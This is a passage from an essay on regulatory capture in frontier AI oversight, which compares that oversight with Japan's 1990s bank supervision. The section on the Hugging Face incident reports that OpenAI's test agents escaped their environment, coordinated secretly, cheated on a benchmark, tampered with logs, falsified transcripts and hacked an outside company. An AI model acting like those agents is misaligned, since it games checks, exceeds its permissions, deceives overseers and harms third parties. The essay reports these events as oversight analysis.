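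In its next large project, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because AI that helps to build better AI could make progress faster than companies or governments can manage. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

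On 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
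| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR suggested that the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI.

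For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR reports that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, but it could not describe some of the redactions clearly.

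Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions covered METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. This is a serious loss because forecasts depend heavily on whether such bottlenecks exist. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, but outside researchers cannot examine that evidence to test METR's interpretation against their own. Still, readers can tell how much is missing, which they could not do with the bad-loan figures that Japan's finance ministry published in 1992.

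### What the August report left out

METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic issued in August. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

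METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It judged that the public report had understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may have been literally true, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two or how unsure the company was.

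Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have passed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

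METR's access was valuable because nobody outside Anthropic could have found the problem in the August report by reading the public version. But Anthropic had chosen to show METR the private version, and a company with more to hide could have refused.

Liam Byrne, the chair of a British House of Commons committee, then wrote to Anthropic on 27 November asking to see the evidence. The company declined on 4 December in a letter from its head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this "a trade-off". The same day Byrne (2026) asked again for the report, in confidence and by 11 December. He argued that the need to keep information from competitors does not justify keeping it from Parliament. Commons committees can formally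 send for documents but can do little to enforce this against a company based abroad. Congress could issue a subpoena, as Mowshowitz and the journalist Kelsey Piper have urged.

### The attack on Hugging Face

METR's other major investigation of 2026 followed an actual incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the attack later that month and said the agents had been trying to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR then called for companies to log such incidents and open the worst ones to independent investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

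OpenAI let three investigators into its offices: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who was working under contract to METR. They spent a total of six days there, without payment. METR published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its own report.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 agents took part in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had found a way to cheat on every task in the ExploitGym test within four hours. They then spent days trying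 to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. In the investigators' reconstruction, the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scoring program worked. This is more specific than OpenAI's first explanation, and suggests that the agents were seeking more than a list of answers.

The terms were better than at Anthropic in one respect. The investigators state in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July, and the investigators concentrated on that period. If the causes lay in how OpenAI had trained the agents months earlier, a review of one week could easily miss them. The investigators also had only six days. To read every message in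 that time, each would have needed to read nearly 4,000 a day.

The investigators found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were fake. Like a bank inspector, an AI investigator has to worry that managers have falsified records, but the models may also have falsified the logs. A developer can therefore cooperate completely and still hand over misleading evidence.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything about the attack. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* complained that the company had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has in American air accidents,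 where it can demand records and question witnesses whether or not the airline agrees.

### Why governments accept these terms

One argument for cooperation is that few people outside the developers have the expertise to evaluate their models. METR needed two and a half people for eleven weeks to examine one question at one company. Another is that the best evidence concerns models the public has never used. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from a single jump, but the scores of its internal models made that argument much harder to sustain. Without the company's help, an evaluator might have reached the wrong answer.

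Secrecy can also prevent harm. A detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help competitors do the same, and faster progress across the industry is the danger METR was investigating. Details of a model's hacking abilities could help criminals. These are good reasons to limit what evaluators publish, but weaker reasons to keep the evidence from officials, who can receive it in confidence. The executive order already makes the government's access to models subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements.

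Cooperation is also fast. METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after the attack ended. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but the duties on general-purpose models took effect more than four years later. A regulator that waited for complete rules would have missed several generations of models.

Officials in Washington have a simpler reason to accept voluntary arrangements. Congress has given them no general power to demand access, so refusing a developer's terms would leave them knowing less. Likewise, METR can decline an investigation if a company's terms are too restrictive, but it cannot carry one out without the company's consent.

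## Does AI oversight show the same signs?

Like Japan's banks in the 1990s, frontier developers hold most of the information their overseers need. That makes capture possible but does not show it has happened. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, anyone alleging capture must show that policy has moved away from the public interest and that the industry's efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Researchers have documented many attempts to influence AI policy but have much less evidence that these attempts changed it.

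### Seventeen interviews

Wei and colleagues based their 2024 study on 17 interviews conducted that January and February. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. None worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviews were anonymous so that people could discuss the policy process in more depth. The interviewer showed interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

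| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer debate towards some problems and solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings, host dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote researchers whose work suits them | 10 |
| Information management | Choose what officials get to see | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
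| Media capture | Influence journalists and news outlets | 7 |

The former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, where they know far more than officials do, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Another interviewee worried that companies in effect set the agenda for regulation when they publish voluntary safety policies.

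These counts record what well-placed observers noticed and don't measure how much any channel changed the law. The researchers did not choose the interviewees at random, and the list may have prompted some of the answers. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it was. The interviewees also named 14 goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to promoting innovation. With so little agreement on what the public interest requires, it is hard to show that policy has moved away from it.

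### What counts as one of 249 instances

A later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), reports a much bigger number, 249 instances of capture "mechanisms" in 100 news articles. The team drew up a list of 27 mechanisms, and two members read each article separately, marked every mechanism they saw and copied out the supporting passages. The count includes only the instances they agreed on after discussing their differences.

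The team counted each mechanism in an article as one instance. The mechanisms include lobbying and bribery, but also "hyping technologies", "playing victim" and disregarding existing laws. Suppose a newspaper reports that a company broke copyright law and insisted it had done nothing illegal. The team could record two instances, one for disregarding the law and one for misinterpreting it, even though no official had done the company a favour. Such conduct may well be harmful, but it is not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. Apart from efforts to shape public debate, evading the law was the most common category.

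The first set of articles came from a private discussion forum where researchers had shared them, and the team had deliberately collected articles about regulation and capture. The second set came from Reuters and covered the periods around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

| | Researchers' collection | Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 25 | 75 |
| Instances of any mechanism | 79 | 170 |
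| Articles with lobbying | 10 | 2 |
| Articles with a "revolving door" between government and industry | 6 | 4 |

Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set and 3% of the second, so the result depends heavily on who chose the articles. The coding also required a lot of judgement. Before discussion, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 cases, and had marked none in common in 35.

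Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not measure how much capture occurs or whether the mechanisms affect regulation. They still call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which is a stronger conclusion than a count of news reports can support. Their list of mechanisms is more useful as a guide to what an investigator might look for.

### Safety research as a reason to wait

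Other work on capture in AI policy is theoretical. Thomas Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025; abstract on Longterm Wiki) argues that AI safety rules have enormous potential for capture and that captured rules could create many kinds of injustice. Dickinson cites Metcalf for three conditions that make high-tech industries especially vulnerable to capture: rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. All three hold for frontier AI, which makes capture more likely but doesn't show that it has occurred. The first two are also reasons Braithwaite and Coglianese give for regulators to cooperate with firms.

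Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, identify a more specific danger. Developers present their tests of dangerous capabilities as rigorous, which makes voluntary promises based on those tests look sufficient. They also describe the science of testing as new, which makes binding law look premature. More research then makes the tests look more rigorous and strengthens the case for voluntary promises. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the second argument in a 2024 letter about SB 1047, a California safety bill. He wrote that the newness of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early."

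The argument resembles the Japanese ministry's case for waiting until land prices recovered, because in both cases there was always a respectable reason to put off a decision. But research does improve tests, whereas land prices might never have recovered. A law that locks in a bad test could also do harm. Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless or that companies run them in bad faith, and their argument does not show that lawmakers would have acted sooner without the tests.

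### The charge that companies keep rules weak

Some critics accuse AI companies of corrosive capture, the kind that weakens rules. One of their main examples is California's SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to document and review a narrow class of advanced models. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that large parts of the tech industry fought even this limited measure as hard as they could. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and a year later the state passed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

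In 2021 Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, and the final act exempts many open-source systems, but not those it classes as high-risk. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to raise the computing power threshold above which a model counts as advanced, so that fewer models would face the stricter duties. In Washington, 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023 represented industry. Birhane and colleagues add that a new political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies.

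These examples meet more of Carpenter and Moss's test than the counts of interviews and articles do, because they connect the industry's efforts to decisions. Those decisions may still have other explanations. Newsom said that SB 1047 would have regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how risky their uses were. An exemption for open-source software also helps universities and small firms. The federal government relies on voluntary testing partly because President Trump and his advisers dislike regulation, and it is hard to tell how much the industry influenced that view.

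### The charge that safety rules shut out rivals

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI "czar" and still advises him, makes the opposite accusation. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in October 2025 he accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this view, a leading company exaggerates the dangers of AI so that the government will pass rules its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

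On a podcast in March 2026, Sacks said that Anthropic wanted companies to need Washington's permission to release new models or to sell advanced chips abroad. He conceded that the company might have ideological motives but argued that its policy would still "create moats" around big companies, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that in August he repeated the charge and said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. When Amodei proposed new federal rules in November, including a government power to block risky training, Sacks again called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

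Sacks's best evidence concerns where a law draws the line between large and small developers. In October he criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill counted any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

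A rough calculation suggests why he was worried. If an AI chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, training a model with 10²⁵ calculations would take about 7 million chip-hours, or about $14 million at $2 an hour. A well-funded startup could afford that, and the cost falls as chips improve. But legislators could fix the problem without giving up on safety rules. California's SB 53, for example, uses a revenue threshold to exempt small developers from its main duties.

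Amodei's defenders reply that he has asked for this kind of protection. Lawfare notes that he repeatedly stresses the need to reduce regulatory hurdles for smaller companies not working at the frontier. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei rejected Sacks's accusation in October 2025 and that Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder, defended Anthropic. Albergotti, who has covered the industry for years, judged that Amodei and Clark were sincere about the dangers.

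A company that sincerely supports AI safety rules could also profit from them. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists in a well-known theory of regulation. Baptists sincerely wanted to ban liquor sales on Sundays, and bootleggers profited from the ban. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large developer might want the law to require what it already does, so that only its competitors would face new costs. Such a law could be too weak to make the leading models safer and still burden smaller firms.

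Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviewees discussed the use of regulation against competitors, and two doubted that it was happening. One pointed out that the billion-dollar cost of training runs already kept small firms out. The other thought that AI companies had not yet built businesses worth protecting, a reason that is less convincing now than it was in early 2024.

Accusers can have interests too. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* notes that Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, which might gain from lighter rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would still let people sue over harm from faulty products, which he prefers to making companies get approval in advance. Product liability spares startups the cost of a licence, but courts act only after someone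 has suffered harm.

Sacks's charge fails Carpenter and Moss's test for now, because Congress has not passed any of the rules he objects to. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that Amodei's November proposals had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, which would be unlikely if the company controlled the debate. But the charge is a prediction and could still prove right. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that other groups, such as lawyers, teachers and doctors whose work AI threatens, could try to capture a central AI regulator. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, sensibly argues that the government should regulate AI but not leave the design of the rules to Anthropic and OpenAI.

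The evidence for corrosive capture is stronger, because companies have opposed bills and sometimes got what they wanted. But this evidence supports at most a suspicion of "weak" capture.

### Evaluators' ties to the companies

Third-party evaluators such as METR could also become too close to the companies they examine. Some of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that auditors would lack independence, and one noted that auditors and company staff speak at the same events. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a developer or might later. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI.

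Yew and Judge compare private testing to the credit rating agencies, which had a reason to give good ratings because the banks whose bonds they rated paid them. METR largely avoids this conflict, since it took no payment for its 2026 investigations. But testers who take no payment can still be swayed by friendships, shared beliefs or hopes of a future job.

It is unclear how much such ties matter. Makkai and Braithwaite found that nursing-home inspectors' careers did little to explain how tough their enforcement was. METR also publicly concluded that Anthropic had understated how fast its research was accelerating, which is some evidence against capture. A captured evaluator could easily have used the confidentiality of most of the evidence as an excuse to stay silent. But one critical review cannot rule out leniency elsewhere, and outsiders can't compare METR's judgements with the evidence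 that Anthropic removed. METR also needs each company's permission for its next investigation, which gives even an evaluator with no personal ties a reason to be careful about criticising them.

### Where AI oversight resembles the convoy

**Control of information.** Japanese banks knew their borrowers and held the loan files, just as AI developers hold the test results and training records. Japan's finance ministry could send inspectors into a bank, but American and British testers need a developer's consent to examine an unreleased model. Companies can also decide to publish less. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, when other developers still published such details. Governments also withhold information, as the Japanese ministry did with its estimates of bad loans and the White House has done with its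 testing framework. However, anyone can test a model once it is on sale, while depositors could not inspect a bank's loans.

**Movement of staff.** A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, left to become a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. In France, the former digital minister Cédric O became an adviser to and shareholder in the AI company Mistral, and lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have helped it. Companies have also paid for technical staff in American government offices, much as Japanese firms lent employees to their regulators. The former congressional staffer said that such experts sometimes make the most extreme regulation less likely, which could mean either better laws or weaker ones. No AI agency appears to place its retiring officials in companies it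 oversees, as the Japanese ministry did. People also move from industry into government. Birhane and colleagues found ten revolving-door cases, four of which involved officials who held a stake in a company while in office.

The Japanese ministry supervised banks that it also relied on to finance the country's growth. The American government also combines oversight with promotion. Its centre for testing AI models belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote business, and Trump's executive order on AI has the word "promoting" in its title. Companies encourage governments to see the two aims as one. Wei and colleagues' interviewees often heard them argue that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China. An official who accepts this argument may treat a restriction on a developer as a loss for the country.

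**Fear that disclosure will do harm.** Japan's officials feared that honest figures would start a bank run. AI companies fear that details of their research will help competitors or criminals. Both fears are reasonable, and they also suit companies that want to keep bad news private. But a bank run starts when the public learns of a weakness, whereas most of the danger from AI secrets comes from a few people who could use them. A developer can therefore tell the public that a danger exists without explaining how to reproduce it. The Japanese ministry could not have told depositors that a bank was insolvent without risking a run, even if it had withheld the details.

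If an official blocks an AI model that would have been safe, the developer loses sales and can complain at once. But nobody can point to a disaster that an official may have prevented by acting early. Japanese officials faced the same imbalance in 1992. Sacks said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that worry about AI is "becoming a panic", which shows how easily critics could portray an early intervention as a mistake.

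### Where the comparison breaks down

Japan's convoy system depended on guaranteeing banks a profit and promising to keep them in business. No government promises AI developers either. Japan's ministry could reward an obedient bank with a new branch and expect a strong bank to rescue a weak one, because regulation made banking licences valuable. AI officials have no such rewards, so they have less to offer in return for cooperation and less reason to cover up a company's weakness to save it. This could change if a government came to depend on one developer for its defence or for much of the economy's growth.

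AI developers also compete fiercely, while Japanese banks grew at about the same rate and seldom tried to drive one another out of business. A company can gain if a rival's model turns out to be unsafe, and the government learned of the weakness in Anthropic's models in June 2026 from another company, Amazon. But competition also leads companies to withhold information. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report because of the risk of helping other developers. Each developer may also cut back on safety work because it expects the others to do so.

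An agreement to slow down together could ease that pressure, but it would bring the industry closer to a convoy. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, accuses the companies of wanting competition law suspended so they can form a cartel. Japan's convoy held every bank to a pace that suited the weakest, whereas an AI agreement would be meant to hold developers to a safe pace. Outsiders would need to see the evidence to tell whether the agreement kept development safe or simply protected the companies' profits.

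Critics of AI companies are heard in public far more than critics of the Japanese ministry were. Analysts and newspapers questioned Japan's bad-loan figures, but the ministry and the bankers could dismiss them. Researchers, employees, legislators and rival companies now argue about AI in public every week, though they do not all get an equal hearing. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of *New York Times* coverage in which 67% of quotations came from representatives of commercial technology companies and 6% from civil society.

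Some AI companies ask for rules, whereas Japan's financial industry fought the 1957 bill on failing banks until it lapsed. Such requests could help a government get legal powers before a crisis, but they could also let the companies write the first draft of the rules. Wei and colleagues report that many firms that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. One test of a company's support would be whether it still backs a bill after legislators add duties it did not propose.

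There is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is. Japanese banks could disguise their losses, but everyone knew what a loss was, and inspectors could eventually measure it in yen. An AI model may do well on a hacking test, refuse most harmful requests and still behave unpredictably when it works alone for days. Experts can disagree in good faith about how to weigh these results, which makes it easier for a company to defend a favourable interpretation and harder for an outsider to prove that an official has been too lenient.

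The most serious difference is that money may not repair the harm. Japan's government waited too long, but it could still guarantee deposits, put capital into banks and pay for the failed ones. Many people lost jobs and businesses, yet depositors kept their savings and the banking system survived. If a dangerous model helped someone cause a deadly epidemic, or if people lost control of it, no rescue fund could undo the damage. An AI regulator that waited for a crisis like Japan's in November 1997 before asking for more powers might get them too late to prevent the harm.

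## Can fixed triggers and prepared powers stop a regulator from waiting too long?

Officials who are free to wait can nearly always find a defensible reason to wait. One safeguard is a trigger, a rule that fixes in advance when a regulator must act and what it must do. Another is to give the regulator powers, money and plans before a crisis, so that it has less to fear from acting. Japan introduced both for its banks in 1998, years after the United States began using a trigger in the early 1990s.

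### The American record

In the 1980s, American supervisors let hundreds of insolvent savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, stay open in the hope that they would recover. Many took bigger risks with insured deposits, and taxpayers paid about $124 billion. In 1991 Congress passed a law that created prompt corrective action, a kind of rule Japan adopted later in the decade. Under the American law, once a bank's tangible equity, roughly its shareholders' money, drops to 2% of its assets, the supervisor normally has 90 days to hand the bank to a receiver or conservator.

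Nakashima and Ogawa note that American regulators had enforced capital requirements leniently and overlooked some banks that fell short, but the new rule led them to examine banks' finances more seriously.

The financial crisis of 2007–09 tested whether the rule worked early enough. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the results in 2011. Every bank that came under the rule for lack of capital and then failed caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund. As a share of the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had never come under the rule. The comparison is a little unfair to the rule because it leaves out banks that raised capital in time and survived. Although regulators told the auditors that the rule encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly, it did not prevent large losses.

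The main reason is that a bank's capital falls only when the bank admits a loss, which may be long after it made the bad loan. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its most recent accounts put it in the rule's top category. The bonds it planned to hold to maturity had lost about $15 billion in market value, nearly as much as its $16 billion of capital, but the rules did not count that loss. Supervisors can also let a bank overstate its capital. A federal agency allowed IndyMac to backdate an $18 million capital injection, which helped keep the lender in the top category. IndyMac failed two months later and cost the insurance fund more than $10 billion.

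### What an AI trigger would need

A trigger for AI needs the same parts as the bank rule.

| Part | American bank rule | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Capital relative to assets | A score for a model's abilities, or for how much AI speeds up research |
| Threshold | 2% of assets, for the last step | A level that the regulator sets before training starts |
| Response | Receivership or conservatorship, normally within 90 days | Closer testing, a delay, or a halt to training or release |
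| Judge | The bank's supervisor | A regulator or independent evaluator who can see the raw results |

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, works out one version based on international bank rules. It covers models that developers use internally, which are often their most capable and which few laws reach. One of its measures estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

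*compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach*

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry. A model with 100 units of training compute, autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.5 would score 40. If its developer kept it in a sealed test environment with a reach of 0.01, it would score only 0.8. Mehta sets a minimum value for reach so that a powerful model never counts as harmless just because it is contained. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which showed why this minimum is needed.

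Another measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by their independence and access. For equally independent testers, an hour through the public interface counts a fifth as much as an hour with full access to the model's internals. Mehta calls these weights placeholders. A model with a high damage score or erratic behaviour would face tighter controls, such as isolation from networks, limits on the tools it can use and compulsory audits.

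Mehta also tries to address late signals. Averages over recent weeks or months would set the basic level of control, but a single alarming test result could tighten it at once. The American government could not impose any of this today, because neither the Commerce Department's export-control bureau nor its AI testing centre has the authority to demand incident reports or enforce rules on them. Mehta therefore proposes to start with a voluntary pilot.

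### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a simpler measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, it gets rewards for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining:

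*perplexity* = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next, though in practice models predict fragments of words. A model that always gives the right word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. If the chance is always one in eight, the perplexity is 8. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss. Lower is better on both scales.

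Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He also published OpenAI's own figures, while recognising that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. This was a considerable concession, given that Anthropic had just redacted much of METR's evidence to avoid helping its rivals.

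*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the measure has remained informative while many tests of AI ability have become obsolete. The measure also captures gains from using computing power more efficiently, which a limit on computing power misses. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) pointed out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such gains.

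Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but he thought basing a limit on loss had three drawbacks. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) gives the details.

**A limit on loss misses gains from reinforcement learning.** OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's index of overall capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. OpenAI's graph supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz observes that it shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity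 might have allowed most of the progress made in those three years.

**Developers can game a perplexity limit.** A company could change its training so that a model's perplexity looks worse while the model stays just as able. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives an extreme example in Larsen, Lifland and Westover's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives every word with a Z a probability of zero. A less obvious version would give those words a tiny probability instead. If they make up 1% of a text, the model gives each a chance of one in a billion billion, and its perplexity on everything else is 10, its overall perplexity is nearly 15, so a capable model would appear much weaker than it is.

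**A limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards the riskier stage of training.** Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

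Something very similar happened in Japan in 1990, when the finance ministry's limit on banks' property lending left out the *jusen*, which went on lending to developers. A firm under a limit has a reason to move its riskiest activity to where the limit doesn't count it.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a perplexity limit would slow progress, using models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of open models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). At that rate, a year's normal progress would take about 23 months under a limit, with a range of 16 to 34 months. Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to the leading companies' models, especially if a limit made those companies concentrate on everything except pretraining.

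Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit as one part of a larger system. They think outsiders would probably notice crude cheating if competent auditors could read the training code and data and try to bring out abilities a company had hidden. Pachocki did not say who would do this auditing. Larsen and colleagues worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so capabilities could jump if the limit ended or one company broke it.

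Kaplan would track three more things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. More measures would make a trigger harder to game, but only if crossing the threshold on any one of them were enough to set it off. If officials could weigh the measures against one another, a developer could argue that good results on some outweighed a bad result on another.

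The definition of each measure also needs protection. When Japan's finance ministry broadened its definition of bad loans in January 1998, the published total more than tripled. The change was overdue, but the ministry could have narrowed the definition just as easily. An AI regulator could require developers to report results under both the old and new definitions for a year or two after any change, which would show whether a fall in a model's risk score came only from the new definition.

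### A threshold crossed on expectations

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for how much AI accelerates progress, and it applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations and its overall rate of progress.

A trigger of this kind can take effect much earlier than the American bank rule, which applies only after losses appear in the accounts. It resembles the provisions that Japanese banks had to make from 1998 against loans they did not expect to recover in full. For AI, the extra time could be very valuable, since a model that greatly speeds up research may soon help build a stronger one.

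But expectations are easy to adjust. A company that wanted to avoid its own threshold could have forecast slower progress, and outsiders would have struggled to prove it wrong. Japan had this problem with expected tax savings. Resona and Ashikaga had very different outcomes because their auditors made different forecasts of future profits. Anthropic's announcement also left open whether its July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, as METR suspected.

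Anthropic both wrote the threshold and decided it had been met. California's law now requires the company to follow its published safety framework, but the company can rewrite that framework. A public regulator could make forecasts harder to manipulate by requiring each developer to file one, with supporting evidence, before training a model. If a company's forecasts repeatedly turned out too low, the regulator could use its own forecasts instead.

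### Does a regulator without a remedy avoid the diagnosis?

A trigger is of little use if the response it requires is impossible or disastrous. Some defenders of Japan's finance ministry argue that it delayed because it had no safe way to deal with insolvent banks. If they are right, giving officials a usable remedy should also make them more willing to look for problems.

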